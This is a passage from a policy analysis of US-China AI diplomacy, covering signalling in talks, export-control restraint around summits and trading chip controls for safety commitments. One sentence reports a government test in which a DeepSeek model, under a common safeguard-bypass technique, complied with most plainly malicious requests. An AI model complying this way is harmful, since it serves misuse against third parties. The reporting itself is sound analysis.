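States tend to seek talks when they are already prepared to settle, so the table does not prove that talks end wars. It does show that about three-quarters of all rounds failed. Min also found that in the 60 days after failed talks, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked at the start of the war. He thinks these states, which had had less time to prepare than their attackers, used the lull to mobilise.

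Outside pressure to negotiate also changes what an offer to talk reveals. States at war negotiated on 11 percent of days before 1945 and 28 percent afterwards. Min attributes the rise largely to the United Nations and other institutions that press for talks. When everyone expects talks, a government can agree to them without seeming desperate, but it can also agree without wanting peace. This is consistent with *Talking While Fighting* (Min 2020), which finds that talks have been a much poorer guide to whether a war is about to end since 1945 than they were before.

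Governments do this in peacetime too. In the 1970s, several of America's NATO allies wanted to cut their conventional forces. The United States opposed this, so it proposed that NATO negotiate reductions with the Soviet bloc. Both superpowers encouraged the talks and let them drag on for years, while the allies largely maintained their military spending.

Critics of the AI talks could reasonably suspect Beijing of a similar plan. China is behind in advanced chips, so it would gain from a delay if Washington held back new restrictions during the talks. Long, fruitless talks would help China much less if Washington carried on as before, as it did with its chip rules in November 2026.

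### What changes when the rivals are at peace

Leaders who are not at war also worry about looking weak. In June 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed that an offer to negotiate over Berlin might look like weakness to the Soviets. India and Pakistan have often refused dialogue for the same reason. Patricia Kim, another respondent in the roundtable, thought the concern was universal and saw it in the US-China trade war of the time.

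Still, the wartime theory depends on what an enemy can do once it infers weakness, and in peacetime it can usually do less. An army can launch an offensive without the other side's permission. If Beijing decided that Washington was desperate for talks on AI, its most obvious response would be to ask for more chips, which Washington could refuse. Beijing could back the request by threatening to restrict rare earths, but it could make that threat without any AI talks.

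An offer also reveals less when the two sides are already in contact. States at war normally start out refusing to talk, so an offer from one of them marks a change of policy. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, trade officials who meet often, and presidents who met three times between May and November 2026. Beijing can infer little about Washington's confidence in its own strength from one more set of meetings.

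Mastro speculated in her reply to the reviewers that domestic politics matters more the further two countries are from war. If she is right, an American president who proposes talks has as much reason to worry about looking weak to voters as to Beijing.

### How the public judges a conciliatory gesture

Experiments have tested how voters react when a leader makes a conciliatory gesture towards a rival. In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans to imagine a president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. Some were told he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. In half the cases he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he left things as they were.

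The gesture was unpopular whoever made it, but it raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by only 12. Participants then learned how China had responded. If China had taken advantage of the gesture, they punished both kinds of president, the dove more heavily. If China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support and the dove still lost some.

The paper on this research, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), gives two reasons for the difference. Voters have more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk adopts it, and they come to see the hawk as a moderate.

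In two further experiments, in April and May 2021, Americans read about a Russian president, again either a hawk or a dove, who closed some of his country's Arctic bases. They then chose whether the United States should close some of its own, keep the same number or build more. The first experiment had 2,389 participants and the second had 2,186.

| Stronger side in the Arctic at the start | Russian bases closed | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
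|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points (not significant) |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

Participants were more willing to return the dove's gesture, whereas they should have been tempted to exploit him if they took conciliation for weakness. His reputation made no clear difference when he closed a single base and Russia remained the stronger side. When each leader closed one base, participants were 31 points more likely to think that the dove wanted peace. The study also tested whether people favoured the dove because he looked easier to exploit, and found no support for this.

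The participants were ordinary Americans thinking about Russia, and Chinese officials might react differently. But the participants who most resembled political elites, for instance in education and income, answered much like the rest, so the results are a slightly better guide to how officials think.

A bigger difficulty is that every gesture in these experiments was a concession, such as withdrawing troops or closing bases, whereas officials can meet to discuss AI accidents without giving anything up. Voters would probably object less to a meeting than to a withdrawal, and a rival would have less reason to do anything in return.

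Trump is better known for threats than for conciliation, and the results suggest that this reputation would protect him at home if he talked to Beijing. But people abroad are more likely to doubt that a hawk means what he says, so Chinese officials may be more inclined to suspect a trick than to see weakness.

### How Beijing might read Washington's offer on AI

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees Washington's desire for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up in AI. Domino Theory, a news site, reported his view in May 2026. He would accept a narrow dialogue on AI safety, but only alongside tighter chip controls.

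Bessent took almost the opposite view that month. He told CNBC he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". In Mastro's terms, he was claiming that the United States had already shown its strength and could therefore talk without looking weak.

Both could be right, because a strong government can still be too eager, and Bessent's argument rebuts only the charge of weakness. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Min quotes, worried that a rival would see mere willingness to negotiate as "excessive eagerness". A president whose country leads in every important technology might still want a successful summit so badly that he would make concessions to get one.

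No one can check what would have happened if China had been ahead, either. The United States led in advanced chips in May 2024 too, yet the Geneva meeting achieved little. A lead may make offering talks safer, but it does not ensure that the other side will find them useful.

An American lead also gives Beijing a different reason for suspicion. Some people in China suspected that an AI slowdown was meant to preserve that lead. They were wary of a strong rival, which is nearly the opposite of seeing an offer to talk as a sign of weakness. Chinese experts publicly welcomed the talks, but that is weak evidence of what officials privately concluded, because a government that saw a chance to gain an advantage would have no reason to announce it.

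Beijing's demands are better evidence. If McGuire is right, Beijing should have asked for more once Washington showed interest in talking. But it objected to chip controls in Geneva, won the suspension of an export rule at Busan without any AI talks, and asked for looser controls again in September 2026. It seems to want looser controls whether or not Washington wants to talk about AI. It may have demanded more in private, but the public record shows no clear sign of it.

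The Chinese side was interested in talks as well as Washington, as Zhao Hai's and Fu Ying's appeals before the Beijing summit made clear. When both sides are known to want a meeting, neither reveals much by agreeing to one.

A government that still worries about looking weak can demonstrate its strength as well as assert it. In 1964 Fidel Castro sent President Johnson a private message proposing that Cuba and the United States negotiate, and asked him not to take it "as a sign of weakness". The request proved little, because a weak leader could have made it too. Tightening chip rules in the week of a summit is more convincing, because a government desperate for the meeting would hesitate to risk it.

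There is much stronger evidence that leaders fear looking weak than that a peacetime offer to talk makes a rival demand more. Critics of such offers have a stronger case when one side visibly needs a meeting, or needs it to succeed by a certain date.

Mastro recommends that the United States declare itself open to talks at any stage of any conflict, so that an enemy can't infer anything from its willingness to talk. A regular AI dialogue could have the same effect, because neither government would have to ask for the next session. If the two sides broke it off after every quarrel, one of them would have to propose resuming it, and the other could ask for something in return.

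## What governments give up to start talks and keep them going

Even if a meeting is harmless in itself, a government can make a concession by holding back other measures so that the rival does not cancel it. This concession is harder to see than a chip sale because an unpublished rule leaves little evidence. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who wanted tougher measures and lost the argument. They know more than outsiders do, but they also have a motive to blame diplomacy for delays that had other causes.

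The table lists the main US decisions since 2023 to hold back, suspend or relax measures against China while a meeting or deal was in prospect. The evidence for the 2023 delays, the 2025 freeze and the bans shelved by early 2026 comes from press reports that the US government did not confirm.

| Date | What Washington held back or relaxed | Talks at stake | What it got | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
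| February to May 2023 | A stricter rule on sales to Huawei; sanctions over Xinjiang | The secretary of state's visit to Beijing | The visit, in June | Sensitive measures need careful "sequencing" |
| First half of 2025 | New export controls in general | Trade; a Trump-Xi meeting | The Busan meeting, in October | None |
| July 2025 | Limits on chip-design software; a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip | Trade | Easier access to Chinese rare earths | Part of a trade deal |
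| November 2025 | The rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Trade | Suspension of China's new rare-earth controls | Part of a trade deal |
| December 2025 | The ban on H200 sales | Trade, if any | 25 percent of the revenue; no announced return from China | It would protect national security and American jobs |
| By February 2026 | Bans on some Chinese telecoms services, routers, trucks and data-centre equipment | Trade; the Beijing summit | The summit, in May | Commerce said it was actively using its powers |
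| November 2026 | The affiliates rule, for two more months | Trade | Two more months of Chinese suspensions | More time for economic talks |

### Measures held back for a visit in 2023

On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* (Martina, 2023) describes an email that Rick Waters, who led China policy at the State Department, sent his staff two days later. Waters passed on Blinken's guidance "to push non-balloon actions to the right", meaning to delay them, and said staff could return to them in a few weeks.

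Three months later, according to Martina's four sources, many of these actions had still not been taken. The Commerce Department had prepared a rule to revoke licences for sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and the defence and energy departments were ready to back it in late February. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman did not support it while her department was trying to revive Blinken's trip, so the committee that decides such matters never voted on it. The State Department had also postponed sanctions over Xinjiang in October 2022 and again in January 2023, the second time because they would have come too close to the originally planned visit.

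Beijing encouraged this restraint. A Chinese official confirmed to Reuters that Blinken's visit was more likely to happen if Washington shelved the balloon affair, and said China did not want the FBI to publish its findings about the wreckage.

The government disputed parts of this account. A senior State Department official pointed to a record number of sanctions and export controls under President Biden, and said that officials had to choose the order of such measures carefully. According to Senator Hagerty's office (2023), a Commerce Department official said of Huawei at a Senate hearing, "we do not have a draft rule in place at this time." One of Martina's sources had said that the rule was already written. The two statements could both be true, because the official was describing only the situation at the time of the hearing.

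Commerce did act against six Chinese organisations within days of the balloon incident, as Segal (2023) noted in *Cyber Week in Review*. But that was a response to the balloon, and Waters had asked his staff to delay only the other measures. McCaul (2023), the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to Blinken of "weakness and passivity".

Waters' email is the best evidence that Washington delays measures to protect a meeting, because it is a written instruction rather than a disappointed official's recollection. The delay was also long, as Commerce did not revoke a batch of Huawei licences, including some for Intel and Qualcomm, until May 2024. In return, Washington got Blinken's visit, which helped prepare the Woodside summit, where the two presidents agreed to talk about AI. Restraint may therefore have helped bring about the first AI talks, but those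 talks cannot have been the reason for the restraint, because nobody had yet agreed to hold them.

### Trade and rare earths in 2025

On 4 April 2025, during the trade war, China imposed export controls on seven rare-earth elements, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The United States responded with its own restrictions, including a licence requirement for exporting chip-design software. The two sides met in London in June. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had agreed to "take down our countermeasures" in return for an end to Chinese export restrictions. Semafor reported in *US eases restrictions on chip exports to China* (2025) that by early July a major software company no longer needed licences for its Chinese business.

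Each government in effect gave up a restriction it had recently imposed in exchange for the other doing the same. Washington ended up about where it had been in the spring, so the deal is poor evidence that one concession leads to another, although it confirmed to Beijing that pressure over rare earths worked.

The reported freeze on new controls is more troubling. On 28 July the *Financial Times* reported that the office in charge of export controls had been told to avoid tough moves on China, so as not to disrupt trade talks or hurt Trump's chance of meeting Xi that year. The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025) adds that Reuters could not immediately verify this and that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered its questions.

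If there was a freeze, it was incomplete or ended soon. In September Commerce blacklisted 23 organisations in China, including an institute it accused of supporting the balloon programme (The Washington Times, 2025). On 30 September Commerce published the affiliates rule, which applied to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Nine days later Beijing announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, and at the end of October both governments backed down at Busan. China also agreed to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain (Fortune, 2025).

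Washington suspended the affiliates rule when it was only six weeks old, so the suspension looks more like giving back a bargaining chip than giving up an established defence, whether or not officials wrote the rule for bargaining. Washington also made the suspension easy to reverse. In its notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The bureau expected the suspension to spare companies only 245 licence applications in a year. That figure probably understates what China gained, since some companies would not have applied for licences they expected the bureau to refuse.

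Governments can also delay action against a rival as a bargaining tactic. In 2019 the first Trump administration had for months had plans to act against Huawei but held back while trade talks continued, according to Fortune's *Trump Blacklisted Huawei After China Trade War Negotiations Stalled* (2019). When the talks reached an impasse and Washington no longer thought a deal was close, it blacklisted the company within days.

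### The H200 decision and the bans that Washington shelved

Allowing H200 sales was a bigger step than either of these suspensions because it relaxed a control that had been in force for years. China announced nothing in return. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025), the chip was at least a generation ahead of China's best technology, and the decision raised the question of how far Trump would go to steady relations with Xi.

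Trump announced the decision about six weeks after Busan, and in January 2026 Commerce began to consider applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions both the summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but neither proves why Trump agreed. He kept Nvidia's top products off the Chinese market, so he did not give Beijing or Nvidia everything they wanted.

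A month later Reuters found that the administration had shelved another set of measures before Trump's trip to Beijing, then planned for April. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* lists a ban on China Telecom's American operations, restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, and proposed bans on sales of TP-Link routers and Chinese electric trucks and buses. Two sources said that after Busan, managers told the staff who police foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia".

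These measures would have kept Chinese products and services out of the United States, so shelving them gave China no new technology. The risk was spying or sabotage through equipment inside American networks. Matt Pottinger thought it ironic that Washington was trying to escape China's hold over rare earths while letting Beijing gain influence over telecoms and data centres.

Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, was not surprised. She said Beijing had made it clear that a stable relationship meant no more export controls or similar technology measures, and that it was willing to use rare earths to enforce this. "It ties the president's hands," she added. But the same Reuters report contains evidence for a different cause. Two sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of these matters, had been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed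 approval from Lutnick and the White House. Part of the delay therefore began months before the truce.

AI talks do not seem to have been a motive. According to Domino Theory, the first news that the two governments were considering them came on 6 May, about a week before the summit.

### Tougher rules that did not stop the talks

If every meeting required restraint on chips, Washington could not have tightened its rules just before one. It has done so repeatedly.

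- On 17 October 2023 the Biden administration extended its chip controls to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Xi still came to Woodside four weeks later.
- In May 2024 it revoked the Huawei licences about a week before the Geneva meeting on AI. The Chinese delegation attended.
- On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after Biden met Xi in Lima, it blacklisted 140 organisations and restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

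The October 2023 rule is the most useful of these cases. The administration had delayed the Huawei measure in the spring to get Blinken to Beijing, but it went ahead with this rule in the autumn, when Beijing could still have cancelled the much more important Woodside meeting. The rule also hurt China's AI companies more than the Huawei measure probably would have. The May 2024 revocations are the only case involving a meeting devoted to AI, although the licences covered ordinary chips for Huawei's laptops and phones.

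The December 2024 case is weaker evidence because, given the dates, Biden's officials may have waited until the Lima meeting was over.

Beijing also retaliated that time. The day after the December rules came out, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. But it did not show how much damage it could do with rare earths until April 2025, when it first restricted them in this way. The United States showed the most restraint in the ten months after that, under a president who also cared more than Biden did about a trade deal. Either the rare earth restrictions or the new president's priorities could explain why talks and tough chip rules went together more easily in 2023 and 2024.

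### Chip sales around the summits of autumn 2026

Neither government announced any easing of export controls at the September summit, as Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*. In May, according to the US trade representative, the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

By then the main obstacle to H200 sales was in China. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, but Chinese customs officers were blocking shipments, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Some chips got through in the following weeks. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more, roughly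 four-fifths of the total Washington had allowed, were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even though they are short of computing power. So the "paucity of orders" that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit did not mean that they had enough chips. China was turning away most of the H200s, so it was unlikely to seek licences for them through AI talks. It could still want a better chip, such as Nvidia's B30A, which Washington had not agreed to sell.

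On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

On 9 November, Washington officially extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule would otherwise have returned the next day. At the same time, Beijing extended its own suspensions of tariffs, port fees and measures against more than two dozen American companies and organisations, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026).

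The new chip rule came a week later. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Commerce saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on to China. Overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences. The licence requirements have large exceptions for American companies that run data centres in the five countries and for systems used for online shops and social media.

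AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a much longer delay behind this rule. Early in 2025 Commerce declined to enforce a Biden-era rule on global chip sales and promised to replace it, but did nothing until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. This may have helped China more than any decision in the table, but the report does not link the delay to any talks. Nvidia had strongly opposed the Biden rule.

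On 23 November, four days after Trump and Xi met, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Megaspeed denies breaking any law. Disagreement within the administration is a simpler explanation for the timing than a decision to wait until the summit was over. Bessent had said that four agencies wanted the listing and Commerce did not. He had confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room two weeks before the summit, according to a CNN report summarised in *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy Over Reluctance* (2026).

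### Beijing cancels meetings too

China has twice broken off security talks in recent years, both times over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change. The two presidents agreed fifteen months later, at Woodside, to restore the military contacts. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which had begun only the previous November, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

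Beijing achieved little in 2024 by suspending a forum that Washington wanted. In October the Biden administration approved about $2 billion in further arms for Taiwan, and Xi still met Biden in Lima three weeks later.

In 2026 Beijing may have had more success without breaking off talks. After the May summit, Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth roughly $14 billion, and called it a negotiating chip. No public evidence connects the delay with AI. Jerdén and colleagues found no publicly confirmed new concession on Taiwan in September, though Jerdén thought Xi might see the delay as proof of Chinese leverage. If Trump released the package after getting something for it, the delay would have been a tactic like the one he used over Huawei in 2019. If he withheld it for good merely to keep relations smooth, that would be appeasement in Treisman's sense, and a more serious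 case than any chip licence.

Threatening to cancel a meeting works only if the other side wants the meeting more. In November 2026 Beijing called the new chip rule economic coercion and threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the summit. American officials had been preparing for retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Instead, on 24 November, the day after the Megaspeed listing, China extended its suspension of some controls on exports to the United States until 27 January. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) does not name the goods, but the dates match those of the suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

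Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing showed restraint because Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions inside the administration and considered Trump their best hope of stopping more controls (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). So in this case it was Beijing that held back a measure to protect its relations with Washington.

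### Trade, minerals, lobbying or AI

Six of the seven decisions in the table involved or may have involved trade, and the other protected a diplomatic visit. No one has shown that any of them was made to protect AI talks. Only the last came while an AI dialogue existed, and Beijing matched it with suspensions of its own under the trade truce.

Chinese pressure over rare earths explains more of these decisions than any other factor. China applied it shortly before the London deal and again before Busan. Fear of more pressure would also explain why the administration shelved bans on trucks and routers, which have little to do with AI. The pressure had not ended by September 2026, when American officials were still complaining that deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

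Company lobbying is a better explanation for the chip sales. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in the H20 and H200, but no obvious reason to care what happened to China Telecom. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, as the consultancy Rhodium Group noted, and the administration agreed to license the H20 that month. A *Financial Times* report, excerpted on OODA Loop, attributes the reversal to his lobbying. Ray Wang, a chip researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), saw the licences as part of the trade truce, and Lutnick said the same at the time. Both accounts can be true, because a president looking for something to offer Beijing will listen to a company that wants to sell chips there.

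Trump's views also matter, but they are unclear. When asked in November about the dispute between his officials, he said that one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Because the president seems to have no strong preference, chip policy can depend on which department has more influence that month.

Washington showed the most restraint on chip controls from the summer of 2025 to the following February, when there were no AI talks. It agreed to talks in May 2026, and its toughest new rule came two months after the dialogue began. This timing suggests that the talks did not make Washington softer on chips. Commerce said that the rule was written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose head, Bessent, had opened the AI dialogue in September. One of the officials in charge of the talks therefore pushed for stricter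 export controls, although critics fear that such officials will sacrifice controls to protect talks.

The November rule doesn't settle the matter, because the administration was under unusual pressure and might otherwise have waited until after the summit. Huang had resigned days earlier after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. American intelligence reportedly suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. (Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November.) Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, thought the revelations had discredited his case for selling chips to China and swung policy towards tighter controls. *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026) reports that some Chinese observers even suspected American hawks of timing the leaks to stop Trump from agreeing to Chinese demands in Shenzhen.

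In 2023 and 2025, Washington held back measures to protect meetings with Beijing. AI is now on the agenda of the same summits, with many of the same officials in charge, so a critic can still argue that an AI dialogue could add another reason for delay. So far that reason would be minor compared with rare earths and tariffs, and it would be hard to detect without another document like Waters' email.

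Overseas data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, a period that ends in about mid-February 2027, a month after the trade truce is due to expire. If Commerce lets that deadline slip, officials with inside knowledge may again be the only source for the reason, and the first thing to check will be the state of the trade talks.

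## Trading chip controls for AI safety commitments

Washington has eased chip rules to calm trade disputes, but it has not publicly done so in exchange for a promise about AI safety. China could ask for that exchange at any session of the new dialogue. Negotiators call this tactic linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on movement on another. It gives critics of the talks a more direct argument than the fear of looking weak, because once American officials want something from Beijing on safety, Beijing can demand concessions in return.

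### How linkage can help both sides, or only one

Linkage is useful when each side cares most about a different issue. Suppose a Chinese rule against publishing dangerous AI models would benefit the United States by 5 points and harm China by 2, while letting China buy a batch of chips would benefit China by 6 and harm the United States by 3. Neither government would make its concession alone. If they trade concessions, the United States gains 2 points overall and China gains 4.

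Suppose instead that the rule would also protect Chinese banks, so that China would gain 1 by adopting it even if it got nothing in return. Beijing could still refuse to adopt it unless it got the chips. If Washington agreed, it would end up with 2 instead of the 5 it might have had by waiting. But waiting would be hard, because the United States would lose more than China from every month without the rule.

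Chips are also awkward to trade because part of their value to China comes from uses that harm the United States. If China used them to build better hacking tools, the United States might lose 6 from the batch instead of 3, and the swap would leave it worse off overall.

Linking two issues can also spread a dispute from one to the other, as Haass and O'Sullivan warned. For example, a dispute about chip licences could stop the two governments from warning each other about AI incidents.

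### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments have tested this once, at their first meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme dangers in detail. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the agencies for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Geopolitechs thought Beijing saw the meeting largely as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate change.

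Four people who attended the talks told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports a stronger version from people familiar with the talks, in which the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls.

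Complaints about chip controls amount to linkage only if a delegation refuses to discuss safety because of them. The public statements fit a complaint slightly better than a refusal. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Beijing took "a stern stance" on American restrictions but also said that both sides recognised the risks of AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology. Both governments called the talks constructive, which is weak evidence of progress because diplomats say the same about many meetings that go badly.

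Participants and former officials have given several reasons for the failure. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) thinks the two sides expected different conversations, because one had sent technical experts and the other foreign policy officials. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the *Los Angeles Times* that Chinese officials "naturally" view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He thought Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were serious about cooperating but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed.

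Only American participants and officials have spoken by name. What the Chinese delegates were told to seek is unknown, and they may have intended only to register a complaint.

Washington then kept its chip controls and, according to Singer, rejected the idea of "chips for safety". Six months later, in Lima, Xi nevertheless joined Biden in affirming human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the whole process as modest and the nuclear statement as its most significant advance.

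The Geneva talks are therefore good evidence against the idea that Washington must make concessions once Beijing brings up chips. They are weaker evidence about harder bargains, because China probably gave up little by agreeing to the nuclear statement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. A limit that slowed Chinese laboratories would be a much bigger request, and Beijing might hold out for concessions in return.

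The *Los Angeles Times* report also describes a pattern that worries some Americans, in which Beijing wins easier terms by saying it is behind. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity negotiations. Washington came to believe that both had put American companies at a disadvantage. Both were negotiations over terms, so the pattern is a better argument against bargaining over AI than against exchanging views on it.

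### Tighter controls alongside the talks

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who expects Beijing to use talks to win concessions, would tighten chip controls rather than trade them for safety commitments. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* lays out his proposal for a dialogue limited to safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign to close every gap in the controls. He puts China eight months behind the United States and thinks tighter controls could stretch that to 18 or 24 months. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. It makes up some of the difference by buying, smuggling or renting American chips.

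McGuire argued that China's willingness to accept limits depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. As long as China thinks it can catch up, it won't accept limits that would stop it. If it saw the gap growing and feared what American models could do, it might welcome an agreement that restrained the United States even modestly. He rejected both loosening the controls in the hope that China would behave well and waiting for a disaster to change minds in Beijing, as the Cuban missile crisis did in Moscow and Washington. Nine months after that crisis, the two governments signed their first agreements on a hotline and nuclear tests.

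McGuire thinks that nobody could verify an AI agreement with China today, but that Beijing would keep one later because it would fear detection by superior American models. He doesn't explain how those models would detect what happens inside a Chinese data centre. A United States two years ahead would also have less reason to accept the limits on itself that he thinks would bring China to the table.

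Anthropic reached a similar position by a different argument in *2028* (2026), a memo published on the first day of the Beijing summit. The company warns that a close race would push firms in both countries to release models sooner and test them less, and that governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months would leave room for caution, and Anthropic thinks safety talks with China go best when the American advantage is large.

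The memo has some evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading laboratories in China had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

But a lead over China only gives American companies the opportunity to be cautious. They also race each other, and Anthropic's proposals would not oblige them to spend the extra months on testing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a model of AI races in which adding competitors increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others.

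Controls that hold back Chinese laboratories would also help Anthropic's business, because it sells access to its models and Chinese companies offer cheaper ones. Researchers at Fudan University argued that the proposals in another of the company's policy essays can't be separated from its commercial interests. But Anthropic also turned away some customers in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China.

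Anthropic's position also owes something to experience in Geneva. Chhabra, who led the American team there, is now the company's head of national security. In his written Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. He urged the administration not to sell China chips like the H200, but it agreed to sell them later that month. He had seen Beijing's approach to AI talks first-hand, but he was also speaking for an employer that would benefit from stricter rules.

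Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks this strategy would undermine the talks it is meant to help. In a reply quoted by Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety work could survive "sharper competitive denial". He also thought that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the memo "inexplicably ill-timed".

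The new chip restrictions of November 2026 did not stop the Shenzhen summit, but tighter controls could still make talks less productive. If Chinese experts spend each session protesting about chips, as their colleagues did in Geneva, the talks will continue but achieve little.

Ding also worries that chip controls could hinder on-chip verification, in which features built into AI chips would help inspectors check how a laboratory was using them. American designers could put such features into the chips they sell, but the United States will have less chance to do this if controls push Chinese laboratories towards Chinese chips. Ding concedes that tighter controls might be worthwhile despite this drawback, and objects mainly that Anthropic ignored it.

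### Chips as part of the price

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023 but has since changed his mind. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that the controls had left China only about six months behind. He wouldn't give them up unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" if that secured a safety agreement.

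The agreement he has in mind resembles the Cold War rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each government would review powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines. Neither would let companies publish the weights of such models, the numbers needed to run a copy. He thinks other countries would have to follow because none can build advanced AI independently. He worries most that criminals and terrorists will get hold of a published model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

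Mallaby based his view of Chinese attitudes partly on about 30 conversations about AI during an eight-day book tour. People kept raising safety without prompting. He acknowledges that this was not a thorough survey, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

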